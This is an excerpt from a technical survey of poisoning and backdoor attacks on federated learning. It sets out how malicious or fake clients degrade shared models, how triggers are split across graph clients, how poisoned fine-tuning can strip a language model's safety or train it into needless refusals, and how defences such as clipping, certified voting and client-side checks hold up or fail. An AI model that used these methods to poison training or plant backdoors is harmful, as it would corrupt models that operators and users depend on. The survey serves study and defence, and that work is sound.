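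This attack is likely to be hard to notice at lower shares. Safety training by honest clients also teaches refusals, so a malicious update may resemble one from a client with many safety examples. A standard safety test would not count an unnecessary refusal as a failure. Operators would have to test harmless requests on many topics because they don't know which topic an attacker has chosen.

*FedDetox* (2026) addresses a similar loss of safety that occurs without an attacker. Clients may unknowingly hold hate speech or dangerous instructions from unfiltered web pages, private chats or stored attack prompts. Ordinary training treats these as good responses and makes the model more likely to produce them, and aggregation then spreads the effect to every client. The paper calls this unintended data poisoning, though under the narrower definition it is an accident. *FedDetox* cleans the data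 on each device before training. This is compatible with secure aggregation because the server does not have to inspect anything, but a malicious client could skip the cleaning.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) argues that existing defences against malicious clients are often unstable on the very large updates of language models and miss subtle malicious behaviour. It applies a probe to the changes in clients' parameters to detect malicious clients. If the server runs the probe, it must see each client's changes separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

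## How many clients an attacker would have to control

Researchers choose the share of malicious clients when they test an attack. In the tests of PoisonedFL, one client in six was fake. *XFED* (2026), a more recent attack, simulates 10,000 clients and makes between 1% and 30% of them malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control about 250 million phones. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Back to the Drawing Board* to argue that most poisoning research assumes attackers who are unlikely to exist.

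### Two plausible attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only untargeted attacks. They classify attackers by whether they can manipulate updates or only data, whether they see the current shared model, and whether they poison once before training or adapt as it goes on. This gives eight combinations, of which they discard six. An attacker who can manipulate updates always sees the model, which rules out two. One who sees the model would choose the strongest method, manipulating updates throughout training, which rules out three more. And an attacker who cannot see the model has nothing to adapt to. Two remain:

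| | Data poisoner | Model poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | the data on the device | the training software |
| Sees the shared model | no | yes, when the server selects one of its clients |
| Acts | once, before training | in every round it joins |
| Highest plausible share of clients | 0.1% | 0.01% |

This leaves out the attackers simulated by Bouaziz and colleagues, who know the current model and design images to imitate a harmful gradient.

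The two ceilings come from surveys and from discussions among experts, including a Google workshop. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they had good access to information about a large deployed system, but the ceilings are still judgements rather than measurements. An argument about cost supports them. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, rent an existing network of hijacked devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware and anti-abuse services, and might have to pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker with the same access and skills would earn more from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware.

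This argument supports a limit on the number of devices an attacker can control, not on their share of the system. In a system with a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 devices, or $2.5 million in hardware. In a system with 10,000 phones, $25,000 would buy another 1,000, which is 9% of the enlarged total. The ceilings are therefore most convincing for the largest systems, although the paper applies them to cross-device systems with as few as a thousand clients.

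### What happens at these shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated three tasks. FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, had 34,000 clients. Purchase, in which the model sorts shoppers into 100 types, had 5,000, and CIFAR-10 had 1,000. The server selected 50 clients per round on FEMNIST and 25 on the other two. The data poisoners flipped labels and could hold about 1,000 times as much data as an ordinary client. The model poisoners trained the model to do worse, then enlarged the resulting update as far as the aggregation rule allowed.

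With plain averaging, the introduction to the paper gives these accuracies:

| | No attack | 0.1% data poisoners | 0.01% model poisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's figures for FEMNIST are inconsistent. Its results section gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, instead of 2 and 10. The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning is also hard to interpret, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

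Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Losses of 9 or 10 points do not fit this description well, especially as they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. Their measure of damage also favours the defence, because it compares the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. According to the paper, a single model poisoner stops all further learning under plain averaging once the server selects it. The highest accuracy would then come from an earlier round, and the final model could be useless. The measure suits an operator who tests every version of the model and can return to an earlier one.

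The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point at the plausible shares of malicious clients. Even with 1% of clients malicious, the loss was less than 1 point in most settings. Without an attack, clipping did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Krum lowered it from 86.6% to 46.9%. In a longer test, where 0.1% of clients manipulated their updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean and fell by less than 5 points with clipping.

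Limiting how much data each client may use also worked well. With this limit, data poisoning by up to 1% of clients had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even when each of those clients held 1,000 times the average amount of data. The limit is practical against data poisoners because they leave the training software intact, so it can enforce the limit, whereas a model poisoner could ignore it.

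These results do not cover backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an attacker can use flipped labels to plant a backdoor despite current defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed to control only 0.01% of the clients to plant a backdoor in a word-prediction model under plain averaging.

### The chance of selecting an attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to sampling, because many rounds include no malicious client. If a share M of the clients is malicious and the server draws n clients independently, the expected number of malicious clients in a round is nM, and the chance of at least one is

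1 − (1 − M)^n.

If an attacker controls 0.1% of clients (M = 0.1%) and the server selects 1,000 clients per round (n = 1,000), a round includes one malicious client on average. The chance that a given round includes at least one is only 63%, because some rounds include two or more and others include none.

| Clients per round | M = 0.01% | M = 0.1% | M = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 22% |
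| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The simulations used 25 or 50 clients per round, but production systems may use up to 5,000. Sampling then protects plain averaging much less, because a larger round is more likely to include a client the attacker controls, and one enlarged update is enough to ruin the round. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that model poisoning was more effective against plain averaging when rounds were larger.

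With clipping, the size of the round matters much less. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50, a malicious client appears in about one round in 20 and has a weight of 2% in that round. If the server selects 1,000, each round includes one malicious client on average, with a weight of 0.1%. The average influence is the same in both cases.

Malicious clients that are rarely selected can still do enough damage if they are selected near the end of training. If each round selects 50 clients and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, the chance of selecting at least one malicious client is 92% over 500 rounds and 5% in the last ten. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, argue that security concerns the worst case, so even a small chance of ruining the final model refutes the claim that plain averaging is robust. The risk is less worrying for an operator who can test the model before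 release and repeat the last rounds.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the view of Shejwalkar and colleagues. It reimplemented a range of attacks on image, text and tabular data under more practical conditions, and found that idealised tests often overstate the risk. Several attacks that had seemed consistently strong lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. Slow devices are one obstacle, because an attacker who needs to see honest updates before computing its own has to wait for the slowest and may miss the round's deadline.

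Calculations by Chen and colleagues show that some attacks assume control of a large share of the clients. If the server selects ten of 100 clients for a round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four of its own are selected. Chen and colleagues also calculate a 0.001% chance that an attack lasts five rounds in such a system, but that is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times in a row. An attacker with ten of the 100 clients has about a 13% chance of having at least one selected in each of five given rounds.

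### Fake clients

Cao and Gong also dispute the assumption that an attacker must take over genuine devices. Free emulators can run many simulated Android phones on one computer, give the attacker full control of them and raise no alarm with an owner. Fake clients have no genuine data, so the attacker knows only the models that the server sends. The attack, MPAF, makes do with this. The attacker picks a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends

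λ(w′ − θ_t),

where θ_t is the current shared model and λ is a large number. As in PoisonedFL, the updates reinforce one another from round to round.

In tests with 1,000 genuine clients, adding ten fake ones made a model trained with plain averaging no better than random guessing. With 100 fake clients, the attack lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32% under the trimmed mean, even though the server knew how many values to trim. Two simpler attacks with fake clients lowered it by at most 4%. Clipping combined with the trimmed mean gave only partial protection on Fashion-MNIST, where the best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% with neither an attack nor clipping. Selecting only 1% of clients per round made little difference, because sampling leaves the average share of fake clients unchanged.

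Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake clients out, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before using federated learning. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, consider large numbers of fake clients implausible in Gboard or Siri but possible in applications built on third-party code. They also describe an attacker who hijacks a few genuine devices, trains a generative model on their data, and uses the generated data to make many fake clients more effective.

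The disagreement is therefore mostly about how easily fake clients can join. Cao and Gong show what fake clients can do once the server accepts them, but they did not try to register any with a real service. An operator can estimate its risk by checking what a new client must prove before it joins. If an email address is enough, the operator has no basis for assuming that an attacker could control at most 0.01% of clients.

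### Shared software and small federations

Estimates based on the cost of each device also assume that an attacker acquires devices one at a time. A supplier whose code runs inside many apps could reach all of their users with one update. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention this route, but they expect anyone who controls a double-digit percentage of clients, such as an insider at the app's developer, to control the server as well, which would violate the usual assumption that the server is honest. However, an outside supplier of a small app component may be able to alter what users' phones record without having any access to the server.

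Shared software also makes the share of poisoned clients rise suddenly rather than gradually. For example, if four of ten hospitals use the same record system, a faulty or malicious update that corrupts it raises the share from zero to 40% at once.

In a federation of ten institutions, one malicious member is already 10% of the clients, so percentages such as 0.01% do not apply. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical there because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an intruder would have to stay in a bank's systems for the whole of training. A member that turns malicious does not have to break in. The remaining deterrent is the risk of being caught, which is smaller if the server cannot see individual updates.

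In the data poisoning simulation, 50 institutions trained on records from many users, a small percentage of whom were malicious. The attack had no effect even with plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. This is reassuring about a bank's dishonest customers, but less so about an employee who can alter every customer's records.

### Voting among separately trained models

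A guarantee that holds up to a stated number of malicious clients is useful when nobody knows their true share. Robust aggregation limits errors in the model's parameters but does not guarantee any particular prediction. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) obtained such a guarantee by training many models on random groups of clients and taking a vote over the models' predictions. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version in which each client's user ID assigns it to exactly one group.

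As with the partition-based certificates for labels, one malicious client can then change only one vote. Let a be the number of votes for the winning label and b the number for the runner-up. Each changed vote can lower a by one and raise b by one, so the prediction is certain to survive m malicious clients if

m ≤ (a − b − t)/2,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 100 clients form five groups and the vote is 4 to 1. One malicious client can at worst make it 3 to 2, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Two in different groups could make it 2 to 3, so the certificate covers one malicious client. A vote of 3 to 2 has no certificate at all.

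Even a unanimous vote can withstand at most half as many malicious clients as there are groups. If 10% of clients are malicious, the groups must therefore average five clients or fewer for the vote to withstand them, and models trained on so little data are less accurate. On MNIST, with 100 of 1,000 clients malicious and 500 groups of about two clients each, FLCert guaranteed correct predictions for 81% of test images when the clients' data were evenly distributed and 74% when different clients tended to hold different digits. The earlier method guaranteed 88% with 20 malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 74.2% for this kind of voting, compared with 86.6% for a single model.

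Clients need not do more work in training, because each takes part in only one group and the group models converge faster. But the operator has to store every model and run all of them for each prediction, which makes the method impractical for the largest systems. If 0.01% of the clients in a system with a billion phones were malicious, there would be 100,000 of them, and the operator would need at least 200,000 models to withstand them.

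The method suits small federations better. With ten institutions there are 120 possible groups of three, and each institution belongs to 36 of them, or 30%. If the server trains a model for every group, one malicious member can change at most 36 votes. A prediction is then safe if the winning label leads by more than 72 votes, for example 97 to 23. However, every institution has to help train 36 models.

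Cao and Gong object that the earlier method's guarantee does not account for fake clients. The counting argument still works when the groups are separate, since a fake client also joins only one group. But the certificate does not establish how many malicious clients there are, and an attacker who can register a fake client in each of 250 groups can overturn even a unanimous vote among 500 models.

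### Evidence from deployed systems

Chen and colleagues compared 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. All of them offer federated averaging, and 11 list no defence against poisoning. Of the other three, IBM's platform offers Krum, while Flower and Alibaba's FedScope offer both Krum and Bulyan. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that plain averaging was the only rule that federated applications used in practice.

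A platform's list of features does not fully describe the systems built on it. Twelve of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, which normally includes the clipping that worked well in the simulations. An operator may also check devices before they join or test each model before release, and neither safeguard would appear in the list. Five of the nine industrial platforms do not list secure aggregation, so their servers could inspect individual updates if the operator chose to.

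Shejwalkar and colleagues and Cao and Gong argue from costs and simulations, not from recorded attacks on deployed systems. A lack of public reports would not show that no attacks had occurred, because attacks can go unnoticed. An untargeted attack that lowers accuracy by a few points is hard to notice, since the operator has no unpoisoned model for comparison and may believe that 80% is the best the task allows. A backdoor may leave overall accuracy unchanged. Even when an operator notices damage, it may be unable to trace the cause. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, explains that hidden data, differences between clients and privacy protections make it much harder than in central training to establish who did what.

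A lack of reports would be more informative about crude attacks. If an attack reduced a widely used keyboard's predictions to random guessing, millions of people would notice within days. Years without such a failure would suggest that attackers lack access or motive, or that operators' safeguards work, but would not show which.

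## Poisoning graph learning spread across clients

In federated graph learning, several clients train one graph neural network together without sharing their graphs with one another or with the server. A false label in one client's graph can do harm both along that graph's edges and through the client's update to the shared model.

### Whole graphs or parts of one graph

How far poisoning spreads by each route depends on how the clients divide the data. *FedHERO* (2025), a method for graphs whose linked nodes often differ, describes the two most common divisions, which are the first two in the table.

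| Form | What one client holds | What carries a label | Edges between clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many graphs | complete, separate graphs, such as molecules | each graph | none exist |
| Subgraphs | one part of a larger graph | each node | exist, but are missing from training |
| Vertical | some of the features or edges of nodes that all clients share | each node | the clients have the same nodes |
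| One node per user | the user's own features and list of edges | each node | each user reports its own |

Drug companies that pool what they know about molecules use the first form. Each graph is complete, so poisoning works much as it does with images, except that a backdoor's trigger is a small pattern of nodes and edges. Banks that each hold their own customers' part of a payment network use the second form. *Graph Learning* (2025), a survey, adds that one node may belong to several clients, as when a person has accounts at two banks.

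In the vertical form, adding honest clients did little to weaken an attack on edges. *VGFL-SA* (2025) reports that when one client was poisoned, accuracy on PubMed was 60.8% with two clients in total and 62.5% with four. On Cora with four clients, accuracy fell from 62.4% with one poisoned client to 55.2% with three. In the last form, an attacker can add fake nodes with invented features and edges. *Trust-But-Verify* (2026) studies an attacker who does this without knowing the rest of the graph or getting feedback from the model.

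### What a missing edge hides

Suppose bank A labels an account as honest although its owner launders money. The account has traded with two honest customers of bank A and with six accounts that bank B knows to be fraudulent. In the full network, the label looks wrong because six of the account's eight neighbours are fraudulent. Bank A can compare the label only with those of its own two customers, who are honest, so the label looks right. It may have records of the payments involving the other six accounts, but it doesn't have their labels. Bank B has those labels but doesn't know how bank A has labelled its customer.

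Missing edges also change how labels spread. In the four-point chain used earlier to explain label propagation, points 1 and 2 lie between the labels a = +1 and b = −1. The edge between 2 and b has weight 0.2, and the other two edges have weight 0.8, so the influence matrix K has the rows (5/6, 1/6) and (2/3, 1/3), and both predictions are positive. If one client holds a and 1, another holds 2 and b, and the edge between 1 and 2 is missing, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1). A false label at a then affects only point 1, whereas in the full chain it makes both predictions negative. But the weight of b in the prediction for point 2 rises from 1/3 to 1. Dividing a graph therefore limits how far a false label spreads but can increase its influence on the points it still reaches. A client with no labelled nodes gets no predictions from label propagation.

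Most experiments probably understate how much a local check would miss. Researchers usually create clients by splitting a public data set. *Federated Prototype Graph Learning* (2025), for example, follows earlier work in splitting graphs with two standard algorithms, Louvain and Metis, typically into ten clients. Both algorithms keep densely linked nodes together, so few edges cross between clients. In real networks, the suspicious edges may be the ones that cross. *Entente* (2025), a system that detects intrusions from the network logs of several organisations, was tested with one malicious client that observed 495 of the 517 malicious edges, and 492 of those 495 led to other clients.

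### One false label, from a graph to the shared model

The linear version of a graph convolutional network is simple enough to follow a label through both stages. Let x̂_i be the diffused features of node i, which mix its own features with those of nodes up to two steps away. With labels of 0 and 1, the gradient at a labelled node is (p_i − y_i)x̂_i, where p_i is the predicted probability of a 1, so flipping the label changes this gradient by x̂_i in one direction or the other. The client averages over its n_k labelled nodes and takes a step with learning rate η, and the server gives the client the weight α_k. The false label therefore changes the score of any node t, at any client, by

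α_k η (x̂_i · x̂_t) / n_k,

up to its sign. No edge has to connect i and t. The label of a bank's customer can change the score of a stranger at another bank if the two accounts and their surroundings look alike. Missing edges confine a false label in label propagation, but not in a network whose weights all clients share. The formula covers a single training step of a linear model, so it gives the direction of the effect rather than its eventual size.

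The factor α_k/n_k can vary greatly between clients. According to *Personalized Subgraph Federated Learning with Differentiable Auxiliary Projections* (2025), servers commonly weight clients equally or by their number of nodes, including nodes without labels. Suppose ten banks have 100,000 accounts each, so each bank has a weight of 10%. If one bank has labelled 20 accounts and another 2,000, a false label has a weight of 0.5% at the first bank and 0.005% at the second. An attacker would therefore prefer the first bank. Methods designed for scarce labels, such as the one in *Federated Learning with Limited Node Labels* (2024), are meant for settings where each label has the most weight.

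The damage grows if a client fills in its missing labels by label propagation before it trains. In the earlier example with three labelled and three unlabelled points, flipping the label of point a reversed the predictions for all three unlabelled points. A client that trained on all six points would then have four false labels instead of one, and all four would affect its update.

Experiments support parts of this account, but not the whole of it:

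| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| False labels distort a network trained on one graph | measured, mainly on citation networks |
| A client's false labels distort the shared model | measured on images |
| A client's poisoned graphs distort the shared model | measured for backdoors |
| Flipped labels in one subgraph cause errors in another client's subgraph | reasoning from the shared weights |

No published experiment seems to have tested the last step with labels chosen by an attacker. The closest work studies accidental label errors. *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (2025) cites one method for noisy labels in federated graph learning, FedRGL (2024). For federated learning in general, *FedRG* (2026) points out that most detectors of noisy clients or examples rely on the small-loss rule. That rule failed even on a single graph in the earlier example of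 a false label on an extreme node.

### A trigger divided among clients

Backdoors are the best-studied attack on federated graph learning. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe *More is Better (Mostly)* as the first work on the subject. In their experiments, each client held many separate graphs. The graphs came from two molecular data sets, NCI1 and PROTEINS_full, and a synthetic one with ten classes, TRIANGLES. Malicious clients added small trigger graphs to some of their training graphs, gave the altered graphs the target label and then trained normally in every round. The researchers compared a split attack, in which each malicious client uses its own piece of the trigger, with a shared-trigger attack, in which a single malicious client uses all the pieces together.

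When two or three of the five clients were malicious, the split attack succeeded about as often as the shared trigger, or more often, in almost every test. For a graph attention network on NCI1, the split attack's success rate was higher than the shared trigger's by 17.5 percentage points with two malicious clients and by 20.7 points with three. Accuracy on clean graphs usually fell by about 2 points and never by more than 5.8.

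This comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the trigger. The split attack uses more malicious clients, each of which poisons the same share of its data, so it also poisons more graphs. When the total number of clients rose to 10 and then 20, the split attack, with 40% of clients malicious, kept its strength, while the shared-trigger attack, still with one malicious client, weakened sharply. Ordinary dilution by averaging explains both results. In an additional, fairer test, Xu and colleagues gave all the malicious clients the same piece of the trigger and found this no stronger than giving them different pieces.

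Both attacks were weak in a larger federation. The table gives their success rates on TRIANGLES with 100 clients. The shared-trigger attack always used one malicious client, whose trigger combined one piece for each malicious client in the split attack.

| Network and attack | 5 pieces | 10 pieces | 15 pieces | 20 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, shared | 6.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| GCN, split | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
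| Graph attention network, shared | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Graph attention network, split | 3.9% | 3.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| GraphSAGE, shared | 7.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| GraphSAGE, split | 6.9% | 8.8% | 10.9% | 20.5% |

Xu and colleagues say the split attack is still effective with 20 malicious clients, citing the 20.5% result for GraphSAGE. Random guessing among ten classes would produce the target label 10% of the time, and only two of the 24 figures are higher. The attack is therefore a threat mainly to small federations, where two malicious members are a large share of the total.

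A single piece of the trigger often activated the backdoor about as well as the whole trigger, even when the malicious client had trained only on the whole. In image classifiers, single pieces had worked much less well. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the pieces of an image trigger lie side by side, while those of a graph trigger are placed at random in the graph, so the network learns each one separately.

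Their experiments classify whole graphs, and they left node classification to future work. *Bkd-FedGNN* (2023) then included node-level attacks in a benchmark. *FGLBA*, which adapts the trigger to each target node, still describes research on backdoors in federated graph learning as very limited.

### A certificate against triggers, but not against false labels

Later attacks choose the trigger's shape and position instead of generating it at random. One of them is Opt-GDBA, whose designers also proposed a certified defence, GNNCert. *Fend for Yourself!* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues) describes GNNCert as dividing a graph into parts and taking a vote among the predictions for the parts. A trigger of limited size can affect only some of the parts, so it cannot change a prediction that wins by a large enough margin, as in the partition-based certificates for labels.

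This guarantee holds only up to a certain trigger size in the graph that the model has to classify, whereas FLCert's, which relies on a vote among models, holds up to a certain number of malicious clients. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who uses a large enough trigger. Trigger size can also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. When Xu and colleagues doubled it on TRIANGLES with five clients, the success rate of the split attack rose from 9% to 80%.

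The certificate also does not protect against label poisoning. It guarantees that adding a trigger will not change a prediction, but flipped labels make predictions wrong without any trigger, and a wrong prediction can win the vote by a wide margin. Zhu, Mao and colleagues report that the method also lowers ordinary accuracy, because no part contains the structure of the whole graph, and makes each prediction much slower.

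### Can a malicious client check its own labels?

Only the client has its labels and edges, so a check that compares neighbours' labels has to run on the client. If a bank employee falsifies records in the database but does not control the training software, the software could flag labels that disagree with those of their neighbours. But an attacker who controls the software can skip the check and report that every label passed.

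Even with a cryptographic proof that the check ran, a client can pass the check by inventing its whole subgraph and linking nodes that share a false label. The proof could confirm that the labels agree with the edges, but not that either is true, and nobody outside the client can compare these edges with the real ones.

*FedLSG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the defence between clients and server. Each client scores its edges for signs of a backdoor trigger, such as few shared neighbours or links between different communities. A small language model on the client adds a second score based on a text description of the edge. The network then gives suspicious edges less weight instead of removing them, which preserves more of the genuine graph. The server scores the clients in a similar way and gives less weight to suspicious ones.

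The design assumes an attacker who manipulates only data, so malicious clients still run the check on their edges. Zhou and colleagues report that it allowed the lowest attack success of all the defences they compared, on four data sets and against three attacks, but the attacks were backdoors, not flipped labels. The server's score also uses summaries of each client's graph, which a client with altered software could falsify. The formula for a client's weight also sets a minimum. If the maximum correction is one half, a client with no trust still has at least half the weight of a fully trusted one, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

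Another defence runs only on honest clients. Zhu, Mao and colleagues first found that ordinary training by honest clients does little to remove a backdoor. After ten rounds of attack, 200 rounds without malicious clients had little effect, because clean data contain no trigger and so training on them does little to change the weights that respond to it. In their defence, GBHINDER, each honest client compares the shared model with its own model from an earlier round and moves suspicious parts of the shared model back towards that earlier model. They report attack success below 10%. GBHINDER is compatible with secure aggregation because the server does not need to inspect updates.

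However, the client's earlier model is only as reliable as the labels it learned from. If an employee has falsified some of them, the defence would use the resulting errors as trusted knowledge. The earlier model also began as a copy of the shared model, except at the client's first selection, when the client trains a model from its own data.

Even an honest client would have trouble choosing a threshold for disagreement between neighbours. *Rethinking Federated Graph Learning* (2025) divided Cora and CiteSeer among clients and found that some clients had nodes mostly from one class, while others had nearly equal numbers from every class. The paper treats an equal mix as a sign of low homophily, but nodes of each class may still link mainly to others of the same class. The mix does affect how well a threshold works, however. If 95% of a client's nodes share a class, about 90% of edges would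 join nodes with the same label even if the edges were random. Agreement is then weak evidence that a label is true, and a correct label from a rare class may look false.

### Robust aggregation when graphs differ

Clients' updates can differ because of their edges alone. For example, a network with one weight, θ, could classify each node by the average of its own feature and its neighbours' features. Positive nodes have the feature 1 and negative nodes have −1. At client A, each node has two neighbours of its own class, so a positive node has an average of 1. At client B, each node has two neighbours of the other class, so a positive node has an average of (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. Starting from θ = 0, where every predicted probability is one half, the gradient is −1/2 at client A and +1/6 at client B. Their updates therefore move θ in opposite directions, even though the clients have the same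 features and the same correct labels.

If most clients resemble A, the median and Krum follow A and ignore B. The server also cannot tell from this update that B is honest, because a client with mostly false labels can send exactly the same first update as an honest client with an unusual graph. For example, if client A flips a share f of its labels, its gradient becomes f − 1/2, which equals +1/6 when f is two thirds.

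The evidence from real networks is more limited than this reasoning suggests. Xu and colleagues tested one robust method, FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble one another, on the assumption that malicious clients share a goal. It did not stop either attack. On TRIANGLES with GraphSAGE, it raised the success of the shared trigger by about 20% and cut ordinary accuracy by more than 20%. The single malicious client had no other malicious client to resemble, so FoolsGold gave it more weight than the honest clients. An earlier version of the paper also reported that the defence FLAME had failed, but Xu and colleagues withdrew this claim after finding a mistake in their code.

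Defences designed for graphs try to compare something more informative than raw updates. *Energy-Based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning* (Wan and colleagues, 2025) trains each client's model to give a low score, called energy, to genuine examples and a high score to artificial malicious ones. The method uses these energies to select honest clients and adjust the weights in aggregation. Wan and colleagues report that it works even when clients differ greatly and when a large share of them are malicious. Zhu, Mao and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that it uses only nodes and their immediate surroundings, and so does worse at classifying whole graphs. *MultiKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) instead tries to remove the backdoor by training a model to imitate several others. All of these defences target backdoors, and it is unknown whether any of them would limit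 the damage from flipped labels.

A server could also give each client its own model. FED-PUB does this by measuring how similar the clients' subgraphs are and basing each client's model mainly on clients like it. This would protect client B from being outvoted and keep a poisoned update away from clients with very different graphs. But it would also give an attacker more influence over clients similar to it. A malicious client supplies a fortieth of the average in a federation of 40 equal clients, and a fifth in a group of five similar ones.
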